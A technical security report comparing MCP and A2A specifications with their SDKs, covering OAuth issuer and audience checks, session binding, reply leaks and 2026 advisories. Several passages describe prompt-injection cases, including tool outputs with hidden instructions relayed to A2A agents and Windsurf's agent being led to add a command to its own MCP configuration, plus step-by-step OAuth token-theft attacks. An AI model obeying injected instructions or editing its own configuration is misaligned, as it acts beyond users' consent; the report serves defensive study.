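Only the first row contains a breach of a requirement. An A2A SDK can let an agent act without the user's consent, or leave a credential valid after the work is finished, and still comply with A2A. Five of the nine findings are gaps like these in the specification, so fixing them starts with writing a rule. Finding the same gaps in the code adds little information, since developers seldom build a mechanism that no specification mentions.

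The study also models what happens when a bridging program connects two protocols. In the main example, an MCP tool returns hidden instructions, the bridge passes them to a group of A2A agents, and one agent ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol has a rule for the bridge. Across eight such combinations, TLC found counterexamples to 30 of 43 security conditions. However, Zheng and colleagues ran composition tests only on chained MCP servers and on MCP combined with a protocol for coding agents, so they showed the attack from MCP to A2A only in a formal model. That result shows that neither protocol forbids the sequence, but it does not measure how often a real language model would obey the instructions.

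Zheng and colleagues found only one case where a specification made someone responsible for a security control and an SDK enforced it, an identity check in a protocol called ANP. This probably understates what MCP SDKs enforced, because the study assumes a secure transport and so would leave out the Origin and Host checks that some of them had by then turned on by default. The study's tables are also inconsistent in places. One lists the coding-agent protocol's weaknesses as present only in the specification, while another lists several of them as confirmed in code.

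### Whether an SDK can sanitize a tool's output

The one breached requirement is the least precise. The Model Context Protocol tools page states that servers MUST "Sanitize tool outputs" but doesn't define "sanitize". Zheng and colleagues sent five tool results containing injected instructions through the SDK, and all five arrived unchanged. The reference server for fetching web pages also let through all five that they tried.

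In web development, sanitizing has a fairly exact meaning. A browser runs code that is marked as code, so a program can find the markings and remove or disable them. Text for a language model has no such markings. "Delete the old files" may be an attacker's instruction or a line from a manual the user wanted to read, and an SDK can't distinguish the two because it doesn't have the user's request. Removing every sentence that looks like an instruction would also remove legitimate content, such as the steps in a recipe.

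An SDK could take narrower measures, such as stripping invisible characters, giving developers a hook for their own filters, or enforcing output schemas. If a server declares an output schema for a tool, the specification already requires structured results to match it. In the tools page's weather example, the temperature must be a number, so it can't contain an instruction, but the conditions field is text, and an attacker could write anything there.

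The duty also falls on the server, so it offers no protection against a malicious one. It helps only when an honest server passes on text from someone else, as in the web page example. Clients get matching advice to validate tool results before passing them to the model, but it is only a SHOULD.

Zheng and colleagues use the category "Ambiguity-Fail" for documents that don't determine a single correct behaviour. The sanitizing clause seems to belong there, although they classify it as direct non-conformance. In their favour, the SDK did no sanitizing at all, so it would fail under any definition that required the SDK to do something. But a future SDK could delete a few suspicious phrases and claim to comply, and nobody could use the specification to show that it didn't.

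*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, goes further and states that MCP has no normative security requirements. This is incorrect, since the tools page alone has four, but a requirement that nobody can test isn't much more useful than none.

### The dispute over local commands

In April 2026 a dispute arose over behaviour that the specification and the SDKs agreed on. To start a stdio server, an application gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs whatever it receives. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the command doesn't start an MCP server, it produces an error only after it has run.

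This becomes dangerous when an application lets outsiders choose the command. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms this way and reported more than ten high or critical vulnerabilities in products that use MCP. One platform's settings page offered only remote servers, but the software behind the page also accepted a local command. In the code editor Windsurf, injected instructions made the AI agent add an entry to its own MCP configuration file, and the editor ran the entry's command without further action by the user.

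According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, called the behaviour "expected" and regarded sanitizing the input as the developer's responsibility. Tom's Hardware also reported the refusal.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a launcher must start some program and the SDK can't know which programs a user wants. A list of permitted programs is weaker than it looks, because a permitted program may itself be able to run other commands. OX Security bypassed one product's list this way. It suggested that developers either write the complete commands in advance and let users choose among them, or set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands are unsafe.

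The flag would put a warning in the line of code that creates the risk, though it wouldn't block an attack, and many developers would probably copy it from an example without thinking. Wang and colleagues found serious flaws in login SDKs that arose because such duties weren't written down anywhere, which is a good reason to take the suggestion seriously.

OX Security's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is harder to accept. An application is vulnerable in this way only if an untrusted person or text can influence the command, and download and installation counts don't measure that. The six platforms are much better evidence. Comparing the SDK with the specification would not have found a fault in any of these cases. The changelog for July 2026 lists no change to how clients start local servers.

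### Duties that disappeared with sessions

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed some requirements that SDKs had failed to implement. Under the November 2025 revision, a server could assign a client a session ID, which the client had to send with every later request. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed dropping sessions from the protocol, and the project adopted the idea.

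According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that supports only the new revision should ignore any session ID it receives. The revision also removes the procedures for ending a session and resuming an interrupted stream. One of the Python SDK's top-priority reports was about the wrong error code for an unknown session. A server that supports only the new revision has no sessions, so it can't have that fault. The invariant about revoking credentials when a session closes would need rewriting.

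Many servers still need to keep information between calls. The Model Context Protocol tools page suggests that a server return an identifier, such as a shopping basket's ID, and that the model include it in later calls. The server should check on each call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. Otherwise, a customer who learns the ID of another customer's basket could open it.

This advice isn't binding, and an SDK can't follow it for the developer because a basket ID looks like any other text in a tool call. Removing sessions therefore gives SDKs fewer rules to break but moves part of the risk into application code. Akamai, which sells security products, credits the revision with ending protocol-level session hijacking but warns that state managed by applications could expose customer data.

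### One recommendation made mandatory, and several new duties

The release candidate turns one recommendation into a requirement, according to its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server may now ask the client for something, such as the user's confirmation, only while handling a request from that client.

The revision supports this rule by changing how a server sends the client a question. The server used to send it as a separate request. Now it puts the question in its reply to a client's request, and the client repeats that request with the answer attached. An SDK that implements only the new format cannot receive an unprompted question, so the rule holds even if its developers write no check for it. A malicious server can still ask for something whenever the client calls one of its tools.

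In the new format, a server may include text called `requestState`, which the client is meant to return unchanged, so that the server needn't store anything between the two requests. If the text records which files a user may delete, a dishonest client could alter it to name other files. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat the returned text as if an attacker controlled it. If the text affects access or the server's decisions, the server must protect it, for example with a cryptographic code that only the server can compute, and reject any text that fails verification.

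An SDK can do this for every application. Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, a reference page for the Python SDK, describes a component that seals each outgoing value and verifies each one that comes back. This differs from "sanitize" because the SDK created the original text and can tell exactly whether anyone has altered it.

Clients must now also copy the method and, for a tool call, the tool's name from the body of each message into two HTTP headers. Gateways, which route and filter traffic, can then read these without parsing the body. A server that reads the body must reject the request if the headers do not match it. Otherwise, an attacker could get past a gateway by naming a permitted tool in the header and a blocked one in the body, much as with the Go SDK's field-name flaw.

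The new revision makes such disagreements between gateway and server easier to create, because each message now contains the same information twice, in the headers and in the body. It relies on every server to check that the two copies match. The Model Context Protocol release post says gateways can authorize requests directly on the headers, but this is safe only if the server behind the gateway makes that check.

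An attacker could also avoid the header comparison by labeling a request with an earlier version, because a server that still supports older clients may not compare the headers on older requests. The transport page recommends rejecting such requests at gateways that enforce policy based on the headers. The protection depends on this recommendation, but it is only a SHOULD.

Even the comparison is easy to get wrong. Clients encode names that contain characters unsafe for a header, and the server has to decode these names before comparing them. For tool parameters copied into headers, the server should treat 42 and 42.0 as the same number. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the headers lists these edge cases and requires conformance tests for them.

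The revision also added requirements for clients. Besides checking the issuer of a login response, they must store the credentials they receive when registering with an authorization server under that server's identity and never use them with another, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. They also must not automatically follow a link in a tool's schema to a definition elsewhere, because a malicious server could then make them contact any address it chose.

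The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the revision on the day of its release, and the Rust SDK supported it in beta.

### What promoting clauses to MUST could fix

One remedy for weak rules is to turn a small set of security recommendations into requirements, which developers would not be free to decline. This would also help researchers who report omissions. Zheng and Zhang note that they can report a breached MUST as a failure to comply, while a missing protection that no clause mentions is better presented as a feature request.

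The main objection is that, by Yang and colleagues' count, SDKs omit unconditional MUSTs about as often as other clauses. The Origin check was mandatory from the first revision, and six official SDKs still had some version of the gap. If developers overlook a clause, lack time for it or expect applications to handle it, changing one word to MUST won't make much difference.

Under a rule adopted in 2026, a proposal to change the standard can't become final until the official test suite contains a matching scenario. A clause promoted to a MUST through such a proposal would therefore get a test, which may matter more than the change in wording. The rule doesn't add tests for the many MUSTs already in the specification, and a security check needs a negative test, which confirms that an implementation rejects what it should.

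The choice of clauses also matters, and a good candidate is the recommendation that clients validate structured tool results against the tool's schema. The client is the side that needs protection from a malicious server, and an SDK can make the check for every application. The test is also easy to write. A test server returns text where the schema requires a number, and the tester sees whether the client rejects it. Validation wouldn't stop instructions in a field that permits text.

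The recommendation that clients ask users to confirm "sensitive operations" would make a poor requirement as written. The tools page doesn't define "sensitive", and an SDK has no user interface for asking. It would probably become another requirement like "sanitize", which any SDK could be accused of breaking. The project could instead require SDKs to let an application pause a tool call until the user approves it, and let the application decide which calls need approval.

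Promoting the header clause would have to affect more than the SDKs, because the advice to reject older requests applies to gateways. Gateways often come from other companies, and a test of an official SDK wouldn't cover them. A promoted clause would also apply only under the revision that contains it. A server that still accepts connections under the November 2025 revision could keep following the weaker wording for those connections, even if its SDK enforced the new rule for all others.

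## Clients that did not check who issued a login, February to September 2026

The stored-token report concerned a client that could send an existing token to the wrong server. A client can also make a mistake earlier, during login, because the MCP server tells it where to log in. A malicious server can name a login service that the attacker runs, and the client has to detect this. Until September 2026, the official Python SDK could fail to do so and send login credentials to the attacker.

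### From a refused request to an access token

An MCP server with private data usually leaves passwords to a separate authorization server, which may belong to another company. Suppose a user connects to a calendar server whose authorization server is `login.example`. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth clients*, a guide to the Python SDK, describes a login that works roughly like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token, and the calendar server refuses it with the HTTP error 401.
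2. The client fetches a short document from the calendar server, which names `login.example` as the authorization server.
3. The client fetches a second document from `login.example`. It lists the addresses of the login page, of the page where new clients register, and of the endpoint that issues tokens. It also has an `issuer` field, in which the authorization server gives its own identity. OAuth calls this document metadata, but it is essentially an address list.
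4. If the client has no registration with `login.example`, it registers and gets a client ID and often a client secret, which is a password for the application, not the user.
5. The client opens the login page in the user's browser. The user logs in and approves the request, and the browser returns to the client with a one-time code.
6. The client sends the code, and its secret if it has one, to the token address. It gets an access token in return and repeats its original request with the token attached.

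The user sees only the fifth step. The client takes every address it uses from a document it has just downloaded, and the MCP server chose the first document in that chain.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) is an OAuth protection that ties the authorization code to the client that asked for it. Before opening the login page, the client generates a long random string, the verifier. It puts only a hash of the verifier in the login request, then sends the verifier itself with the code in the last step. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash it received earlier.

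PKCE stops someone who intercepts the code on its way back from the browser, because that person doesn't have the verifier and can't work it out from the hash. It doesn't check that the token address is genuine, so a client that sends the code to an attacker's address sends the verifier in the same message.

### Three missing checks

Felix Billières, a security tester, publishes under the name Elliot Belt. In early 2026, Belt, in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, listed three things that the Python SDK's client did not check:

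- whether the issuer named in the address list was the authorization server that the client had asked for the list
- whether the login, registration and token addresses were on the same host as that authorization server
- whether the authorization server had any connection with the MCP server that named it

The first check is a MUST in RFC 8414, the internet standard for these address lists. Belt cites no such requirement for the other two, and both would be hard to enforce. Google, for example, has its login page and token address on different domains, so a client that required a single host would reject Google. MCP also deliberately lets a server use another company's authorization server.

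In the attack that Belt describes, a malicious MCP server names an authorization server that the attacker controls. That server lists the real login page of a service such as Google, but gives the attacker's own address for token requests. The user logs in at the real page and sees nothing wrong. The client then sends the code and the verifier to the attacker, who can exchange them at the real service for a token.

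This attack is somewhat difficult because a genuine login page normally refuses a client ID it doesn't recognise. If the client registers with the attacker's server, the attacker has to give it an ID that also works at the genuine service. The stolen client secret is then of little use, because the attacker supplied it. The attack does more harm when a client is already registered with the genuine service and uses the same registration with the attacker's server. The attacker then gets a real secret, which works until someone changes it.

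Belt's published demonstration is simpler than this attack. One program acts as the malicious server, and another repeats the SDK's login steps using the SDK's own parsing functions. The malicious server names itself as both authorization server and issuer, and hosts the login page. All the addresses are on one host, so the demonstration would have passed all three checks that Belt lists. According to a comment in the code, the login page could be Google's instead, but Belt doesn't demonstrate that version.

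The demonstration shows that the SDK accepted the false list and that a client following it would send everything to the attacker's token address. The captured code and client secret would not open a real account, because no genuine service issued them.

### What each defence stops

The comparison in RFC 8414 prevents impersonation. If the client asks `attacker.example` for its address list and the list names `login.example` as the issuer, the client must reject the list. But the attacker can truthfully name `attacker.example` as the issuer and still include the login page of `login.example`, and the client accepts the list because the names match.

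RFC 9207 defends against mix-up attacks, in which a client attributes a login response to the wrong authorization server. Duende Software (2026), which makes login software, explains that these attacks are possible when a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. This is a realistic risk in MCP because each new server may bring a new authorization server.

Under RFC 9207, the authorization server returns its identity to the client in a value called `iss`, along with the code. The client records the expected issuer before it opens the login page, and compares it with `iss` before sending the code anywhere. In the attack with a genuine login page, the client has recorded `attacker.example` but receives `login.example`, so it stops and the attacker never gets the code.

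This works only if the genuine service sends `iss`, and many services don't. According to Model Context Protocol's *utils*, a reference page for the Python SDK, the client rejects a response without `iss` only if the address list includes a declaration that the server will send one. In this attack, the attacker writes the address list and can leave the declaration out.

The check also fails if the attacker's list falsely names `login.example` as the issuer, because the client then expects the same value that the genuine service sends. According to the Model Context Protocol authorization page, the comparison gives no protection if the expected issuer came from an unvalidated source. The RFC 9207 check therefore depends on the client doing the RFC 8414 check first.

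A third defence is for the developer to configure the application in advance with the issuer its credentials belong to, such as `login.example`. The client then refuses to use them anywhere else. Of the three defences, only this one doesn't get the expected identity from the MCP server. It also works for automated clients, such as a nightly job, which have no login page and so never receive an `iss` value. But it too relies on RFC 8414, since a false list could contain the configured name.

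The table shows which variants each defence would stop on its own.

| Attacker's address list | RFC 8414 metadata check | RFC 9207 `iss` check | Configured issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the attacker as issuer; attacker's login page (the published demonstration) | No | No | Yes |
| Names the attacker as issuer; genuine login page | No | Yes, if the genuine service sends `iss` | Yes |
| Falsely names the genuine service as issuer; genuine login page | Yes | No | No, if it only compares names |
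| Names the attacker as issuer; automated client | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Falsely names the genuine service as issuer; automated client | Yes | Not applicable | No, if it only compares names |

The RFC 8414 rule was the easiest to cite in a report because it was an explicit MUST and the function that should have applied it didn't. But enforcing it would not have stopped the demonstration or the genuine-page attack if the attacker's server used its own name. The RFC 9207 check could have stopped the genuine-page attack, but MCP did not yet require it. When a report cites a broken requirement and an attack together, rerunning the attack with the requirement enforced is a useful way to see whether the two are connected.

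For some automated clients, though, the RFC 8414 check matters most. Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials* describes a type of client that proves its identity with a signed statement instead of a secret. The SDK requests a statement addressed to the issuer named in the address list. If the list names the attacker, the genuine service should refuse the statement because it is addressed to the attacker. If the list falsely names the genuine service, the client sends the attacker a statement that the genuine service may accept. Statements that the SDK signs itself are valid for five minutes by default. Developers can also supply a ready-made statement, which the SDK sends unchanged, so an attacker might be able to reuse it whichever issuer the list names.

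None of the three defences helps if a malicious MCP server names the genuine authorization server and then receives the resulting token. Audience checks are the defence against that attack.

### Closed as a duplicate

Belt reported the finding to Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme. According to Belt, Anthropic confirmed that the analysis was accurate and that the attack could work, but closed the report as a duplicate of a public issue in the specification's repository. That issue asked the project to make RFC 9207 validation mandatory. Anthropic set no embargo, and Belt published the details before a fix was available.

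Treating Belt's report as a duplicate was reasonable for the genuine-page attack, which RFC 9207 addresses. But Belt had also reported that the SDK skipped the comparison required by RFC 8414, and the maintainers could have added that check without waiting for a new revision of MCP. RFC 9207 could not replace the check, and it could not protect automated clients.

It is less clear whether the missing comparison was a conformance gap at the time. The older Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization page explained where to find the address list but didn't tell clients to compare the issuer afterwards, so someone who worked only from MCP's own pages could have missed the check. The November 2025 page described MCP's login rules as based on several OAuth standards, of which MCP implemented "a selected subset". A developer could argue that the subset left this comparison out. In Sun and colleagues'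 terms, the answer depends on whether C, the set of declared constraints, includes rules that MCP inherits from other standards.

Lauber (2026) proposed the change to the specification on 25 March in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*. Lauber considered the RFC 8414 comparison an existing MUST that MCP only needed to restate, and warned that enforcing it could expose authorization servers that had always listed the wrong issuer. For RFC 9207, the proposal required clients to check `iss` when they receive it, but only recommended that authorization servers send it, because not all of them do.

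Lauber also considered giving each authorization server its own return address, so the client could use the address to identify which server had responded. This conflicts with the registration method MCP now prefers, in which a client publishes one fixed document about itself. That document can't list a return address for every authorization server the client may connect to later.

The proposal became part of the July 2026 revision, with reference implementations in the Go and TypeScript SDKs. Version 2 of the Python SDK also had the `iss` check, as Zuplo recorded, but versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 turned out to be vulnerable.

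### The September fix

Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the Python SDK added the issuer checks on 7 September, about half a year after Belt's article. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported the maintainers' advisory on 29 September and credited the discovery to the security firm Cycode rather than Belt. Cycode had exchanged the stolen credentials for a valid token at the real login service, a step that Belt only described.

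The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and the early releases of version 2. It scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity in automated clients and 6.5 in interactive ones, where a person has to approve the login. Servers built with the SDK, clients using stdio and clients that attach their own tokens were not vulnerable. The flaw had no CVE number by 29 September, so security tools that rely on those numbers may not have reported it.

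Model Context Protocol's *oauth2*, which contains the current source code for version 2, shows that the repaired client sets the expected issuer before it downloads the address list. This issuer is normally the authorization server that the MCP server named, or the MCP server's own address if it named none. The client then rejects a list that names any other issuer.

The client also records which issuer each new registration belongs to. If an MCP server directs the client to a different authorization server, the client discards the old registration and tokens and registers again, so that an attacker doesn't get the existing secret. The SDK writes this record itself and ignores any issuer named in the registration response, because an attacker could have forged it.

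One version of the genuine-page attack still seems possible with this code. The interactive client uses the first authorization server that the MCP server lists, and accepts a token address on any host. If the attacker's server gives its own address as the issuer and the genuine service doesn't send `iss`, all the comparisons pass, and the client sends the code and verifier to the attacker. The attacker would still need a client ID that the genuine service accepts. The SDK can't do much more until authorization servers reliably send `iss`, because an interactive client often has no other way to determine which login service to expect.

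Registrations saved before the upgrade are also a weak point, because they have no recorded issuer and the new code accepts them for any authorization server. The Hacker News therefore advises developers to clear stored registrations once after upgrading. If a client may already have connected to an untrusted server, developers should also change the client's secret and revoke its tokens.

### Automated clients that need another setting

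Installing the fixed version isn't enough for automated clients. The SDK implements each kind of login in a class called a provider, and two of these need the developer to name the issuer explicitly:

| Provider | Used for | Explicit issuer after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `OAuthClientProvider` | Logins by a person | No such setting |
| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` | Automated clients with a secret | Needed |
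| `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` | Automated clients with a signed statement | Needed |
| `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` | Older, deprecated provider in version 1 | Not available, so developers should switch to another provider |

For the two providers that need the issuer setting, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Until then, the client still uses whichever authorization server the MCP server leads it to. Setting the issuer makes the client stop if it can't find an address list for exactly that issuer. This is reasonable to ask of developers, because whoever gives a nightly job its secret should know which service issued that secret.

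Many developers may not realise they have to do anything. Before the fix, the official guide's example for automated clients passed the server's address, a client ID and a secret, but no issuer. Code copied from it still runs after the upgrade but remains exposed. The current Model Context Protocol examples include the issuer setting.

The SDK warns developers who leave it out, but in version 1.30.0 it uses Python's standard deprecation warning, which Python hides by default. Version 2 has its own warning class, `MCPDeprecationWarning`. The maintainers are waiting until version 3.0 to make the setting compulsory, presumably to avoid breaking existing automated clients. The beta of version 2 of the TypeScript SDK is stricter about the RFC 8414 comparison. According to the Model Context Protocol reference for that SDK, the check is on by default, and developers who want to skip it have to set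 an option described as "security-weakening".

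## Servers that did not check whom a token or session belonged to, February to October 2026

Issuer checks don't stop an attacker from using a genuine token, and an attacker can get one without any mistake by the client. A client sends its token to the MCP server with every request, so whoever controls that server can copy it. The copy can then be used on other servers unless they check which service the token is for.

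### A token for one service that opens another

Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a server MUST NOT accept a token unless it was "explicitly issued for the MCP server". A token's audience is the service it is for. Many access tokens are short signed documents that contain the issuer, the user, an expiry time and the audience, which is in a field called `aud`.

Kovalenko (2026), in *Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core*, describes a company that connects its AI assistant to an expense server. One tool lists receipts and another approves payments. The company also has a file service, which uses the same authorization server. Suppose an attacker has broken into the file service:

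1. An accountant asks the assistant to open a document. The client gets a token whose `aud` field names the file service, and sends it there.
2. The attacker copies the token and sends it to the expense server with a call to `approve_expense`.
3. The expense server checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time. All three are in order, because the company's own authorization server issued the token a few minutes ago.
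4. If the expense server ignores `aud`, it approves the payment in the accountant's name.

Separate permissions can also stop this attack. Kovalenko's server requires the permission `expenses.approve`, which a token for the file service shouldn't include. But if a company uses general permissions such as "read" and "write" for all its services, its servers can tell the tokens apart only by their audience.

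The audience check also depends on the authorization server. Since June 2025, Model Context Protocol has required clients to name the intended service in every token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support this. Some authorization servers ignore the name and issue tokens with a general audience or none. An expense server then can't distinguish tokens meant for it from tokens meant for the file service, and would have to reject them all to comply with the rule. This gives developers a practical reason to skip the check. In September, WorkOS (2026), which sells login services and so has an interest in the matter, described server-side audience validation as "still widely omitted".

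### A check that needs two changes to turn on

On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of the TypeScript SDK published five security advisories. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, explains all five. One, CVE-2026-111771, concerns the missing audience check and is rated "medium" severity. It affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the SDK, and versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the separate server package that replaced it. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 include the check, but it is off by default.

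To turn on the audience check, a developer has to change two pieces of code. In the SDK function `requireBearerAuth()`, which guards the server's web address, the developer must now set `expectedResource` to the server's own identity. The developer must also make `verifyAccessToken()`, the function that examines each token, return the token's audience so that the SDK can compare it with that identity.

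A developer who sets only `expectedResource` will notice the mistake at once, because the server rejects every request with a 401 error. Returning the audience without setting `expectedResource`, or upgrading and changing nothing, is more dangerous because the check stays off and nothing appears to be wrong.

The rule applies to "MCP servers", so it is debatable whether the SDK ever violated it. Developers could always comply by having `verifyAccessToken()` reject tokens for other services, and KIberblick recommends this to anyone who can't upgrade yet. The patch strengthens the case that the SDK is compliant, but an application that uses the SDK's default settings can still violate a MUST requirement.

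This exposes a limit in Sun and colleagues' definition of the gap, C \ V. They treat V, the set of constraints that are enforced, as a property of the SDK. Here V also depends on the application's settings:

- V(version 1.32.0, default settings) doesn't contain the audience rule.
- V(version 1.32.0, both changes made) does.

A code search like the one by Yang and colleagues would probably find the new comparison and mark the clause as implemented. A scanner that checks only version numbers would report the application as fixed. Both would be correct about the SDK, but the application could still accept the stolen token.

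Turning this check on by default would have been harder than doing the same for the DNS rebinding check. The names for localhost are the same on every machine, so an SDK can recognise them without configuration. It can't determine which audience a particular company's tokens use, and existing versions of `verifyAccessToken()` don't all return one, so a default check would have made many working servers reject every request. The maintainers could instead force developers to decide by making the setting compulsory in a future major version, as the Python SDK's maintainers plan to do with the issuer setting for automated clients.

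### Sessions open to any client with a valid token

Under MCP revisions that still had sessions, the Python SDK didn't check that a session's requests came from the client that started it. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), published on 15 July, gives the flaw a score of 7.1.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have accounts on the same server, and Bob knows Alice's session ID. He sends a request with that ID and his own token. The SDK confirms that the token is valid and uses the ID to find Alice's session, but doesn't check that the token and session belong to the same user. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), Bob gets the reply if the server uses Streamable HTTP. With the older HTTP transport, SSE, the reply goes to Alice's client, so Bob can trigger actions in her session but can't read the results.

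The attack works only if the server uses an HTTP transport that keeps sessions and has authentication turned on. Without authentication, there is no separation between clients to bypass. Bob also needs a valid token of his own and Alice's session ID. The IDs are long random values that he can't realistically guess, so he would have to find one in a log or observe it on the network. Logs are a plausible source for SSE because that transport puts the session ID in the URL, which web servers routinely log.

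Following the specification's advice would have prevented this. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers SHOULD bind session IDs to information about the user, for example by storing session data under a key of the form `<user_id>:<session_id>`. The user ID comes from the token, so Bob's request would produce a key with Bob's user ID and Alice's session ID. No session has that key, so the request would fail.

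The same page contains two stricter rules: servers that implement authorization MUST verify every incoming request and MUST NOT use sessions for authentication. The SDK met the first rule, since it verified a token with each request. It seems to have met the second as well, because it rejected anyone without a valid token, and in that case it left out only a recommendation. One could argue that it broke the second rule, because the session ID alone determined whose session Bob reached and so served as a kind of authentication.

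CVE-2026-52869 is therefore a useful example in the dispute over which requirements to count. Sun and colleagues' definition of C would exclude this recommendation, even though ignoring it can let one user into another's session, but would include the range of `costPriority`, which can do little harm if ignored. Yang and colleagues' broader list has many trivial entries, but it can include a SHOULD like this one.

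Version 1.27.2 records who created each session and returns error 404 to anyone else who tries to use it. It returns the same error for a session that doesn't exist, so other users can't tell whether a session ID is real.

The upgrade may not be enough for servers whose users all connect through one shared client, such as a company gateway or a hosted AI application. The SDK always records the client's ID, but it can record the user only if the developer's token-checking code supplies the user's identity in the `AccessToken.subject` field. If the field is empty, the SDK can't distinguish Alice from Bob, and Bob can still use her session. Developers who replaced the SDK's authentication component with their own have to write an equivalent check.

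### Two clients that both send request number 0

Bob can also receive Alice's data by accident, without a stolen ID. A flaw of this kind in the TypeScript SDK, CVE-2026-25536, became public on 4 February 2026.

Each JSON-RPC reply repeats the number of the request it answers. The official clients number their requests from 0, and every client has its own count. According to GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the server's transport object kept a list that matched each request number to a connection. This works if every client has its own transport object. Suppose instead that the developer creates one object when the server starts and uses it for everyone:

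| Event | What the list says about request 0 |
|---|---|
| Alice's client sends request 0, asking for her payslip | Reply to Alice's connection |
| Bob's client sends request 0, asking for the office address | Reply to Bob's connection |
| The server finishes fetching the payslip and looks up request 0 | Reply to Bob's connection |

Bob's client is waiting for an answer to its own request 0, so it accepts the message, and Alice's payslip enters the context of Bob's language model. The same thing can happen with request 1 or 2 if both clients have a request with that number open at the same time. An attacker with an account could do this deliberately by opening requests with many low numbers and waiting for other people's replies.

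Sharing the server object between clients caused related problems even when each client had its own transport, because the object kept track of only the client that had connected last. While a tool was running for one client, progress reports or questions meant for that client could go to the newest client if the request numbers matched. Notices that weren't part of any request always went to the newest client.

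Version 1.26.0 added guards that block sharing either object in these ways. Sharing is still unsafe, but attempting it now produces an error message instead of a silent leak. The flaw also affected packages built on the SDK. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) covers `mcp-handler`, whose versions before 1.1.0 could be installed with an unguarded version of the SDK, and places the root cause in the SDK.

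The leak reappeared in the rewritten SDK. CVE-2026-111770, another of the October advisories, covers versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the new server package, while version 1 had been safe since 1.26.0. The official add-on packages for four common ways of running a web server (Express, Fastify, Hono and Node) had README examples that created the shared objects at startup. According to KIberblick, developers who followed those examples probably copied the flaw. The maintainers have corrected the files.

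Version 2.3.0 prevents the objects from being shared, so a server that follows the old examples stops working properly after the upgrade. The developer has to create new objects for each request or session, or use `createMcpHandler()`, which takes a function that builds a new server each time. This is inconvenient but safer than the audience fix, which leaves the server working but still exposed if the developer upgrades and changes nothing else.

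It is unclear whether this leak is non-implementation, misuse or an ordinary bug, but non-implementation fits worst. The SDK had code for returning replies, and the guards in version 1.26.0 enforce a rule about the SDK's own objects, not a clause of MCP. A missing check also has no visible effect while every message is legal, but two honest clients sending legal messages are enough to trigger this leak.

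The flaw in version 1 is more fairly described as misuse, because the SDK's design assumed that each client would have its own objects. Docker's *CVE 2026 25536* calls sharing them "the natural but incorrect pattern". Even so, if the natural way to use a library leaks data without warning, much of the fault lies with the library. The misuse argument does not hold for version 2, because developers were copying the SDK's official examples. The login SDKs that Wang and colleagues studied left some of the developer's duties undocumented, whereas these examples showed developers the wrong thing to do.

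The leak was therefore an ordinary bug. The code that matched replies to connections ran on every request, but it relied on a number that is unique only within one client. Consistent with this, OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) classifies the flaw as a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. For version 2, the maintainers added a documentation error to the bug.

### The rest of the October advisories

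The five TypeScript advisories differ in what happens to a developer who upgrades and does nothing else:

| Advisory | Fault | After the upgrade alone |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111771 | Server accepts tokens for other services | Still exposed |
| CVE-2026-111768 | One request can use up the server's memory | Still exposed |
| CVE-2026-111770 | Replies reach the wrong client | Leak stops, but affected servers fail |
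| CVE-2026-111769 | Client forwards secrets to another site | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-111767 | Experimental tasks aren't tied to a session | Fixed |

An attacker can exploit the memory flaw without logging in. When the SDK validated a tool's input, it set no limit on the number of items in a list or fields in an object, so a single request within the default size limit of 4 MiB could crash the server. MCP requires servers to validate tool inputs, and here the code for that mandatory check created a new weakness. The fix adds a limit, `maxToolInputElements`, which is off until the developer chooses a value.

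The client flaw could also send credentials to the wrong party. If a server redirected the client to another domain, the client sent its custom headers there, which might include an API key. For two types of redirect, it also sent the request body, which during a login could contain the client secret. The new versions follow redirects only within the same origin. Developers who can't rule out an earlier redirect to an unknown site should replace their keys.

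The task flaw resembles the Python session flaw because the SDK again did not link something a client had created to the session it belonged to. The task flaw affects only servers that use the experimental `taskStore` feature.

### What 119 live servers were missing

Advisories don't show how many running servers have these faults. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., May 2026) tested live servers for login flaws and found 325 in 119 servers, with at least one in each. Very few of those flaws seem to come from MCP SDKs.

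The researchers found candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices, then sent each one an MCP handshake. This left 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (about 41%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those they examined more closely were test or demonstration servers, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. An audience check would make no difference on servers that require no login.

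Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration, which lets a client register itself without human approval. The researchers excluded duplicates, servers that didn't respond properly and servers restricted to a company's staff, leaving the 119 they tested. They connected to each with the AI assistant in Visual Studio Code, recorded the login traffic and altered some of the requests to see whether the server would refuse them. They confirmed every flaw by hand, using their own accounts.

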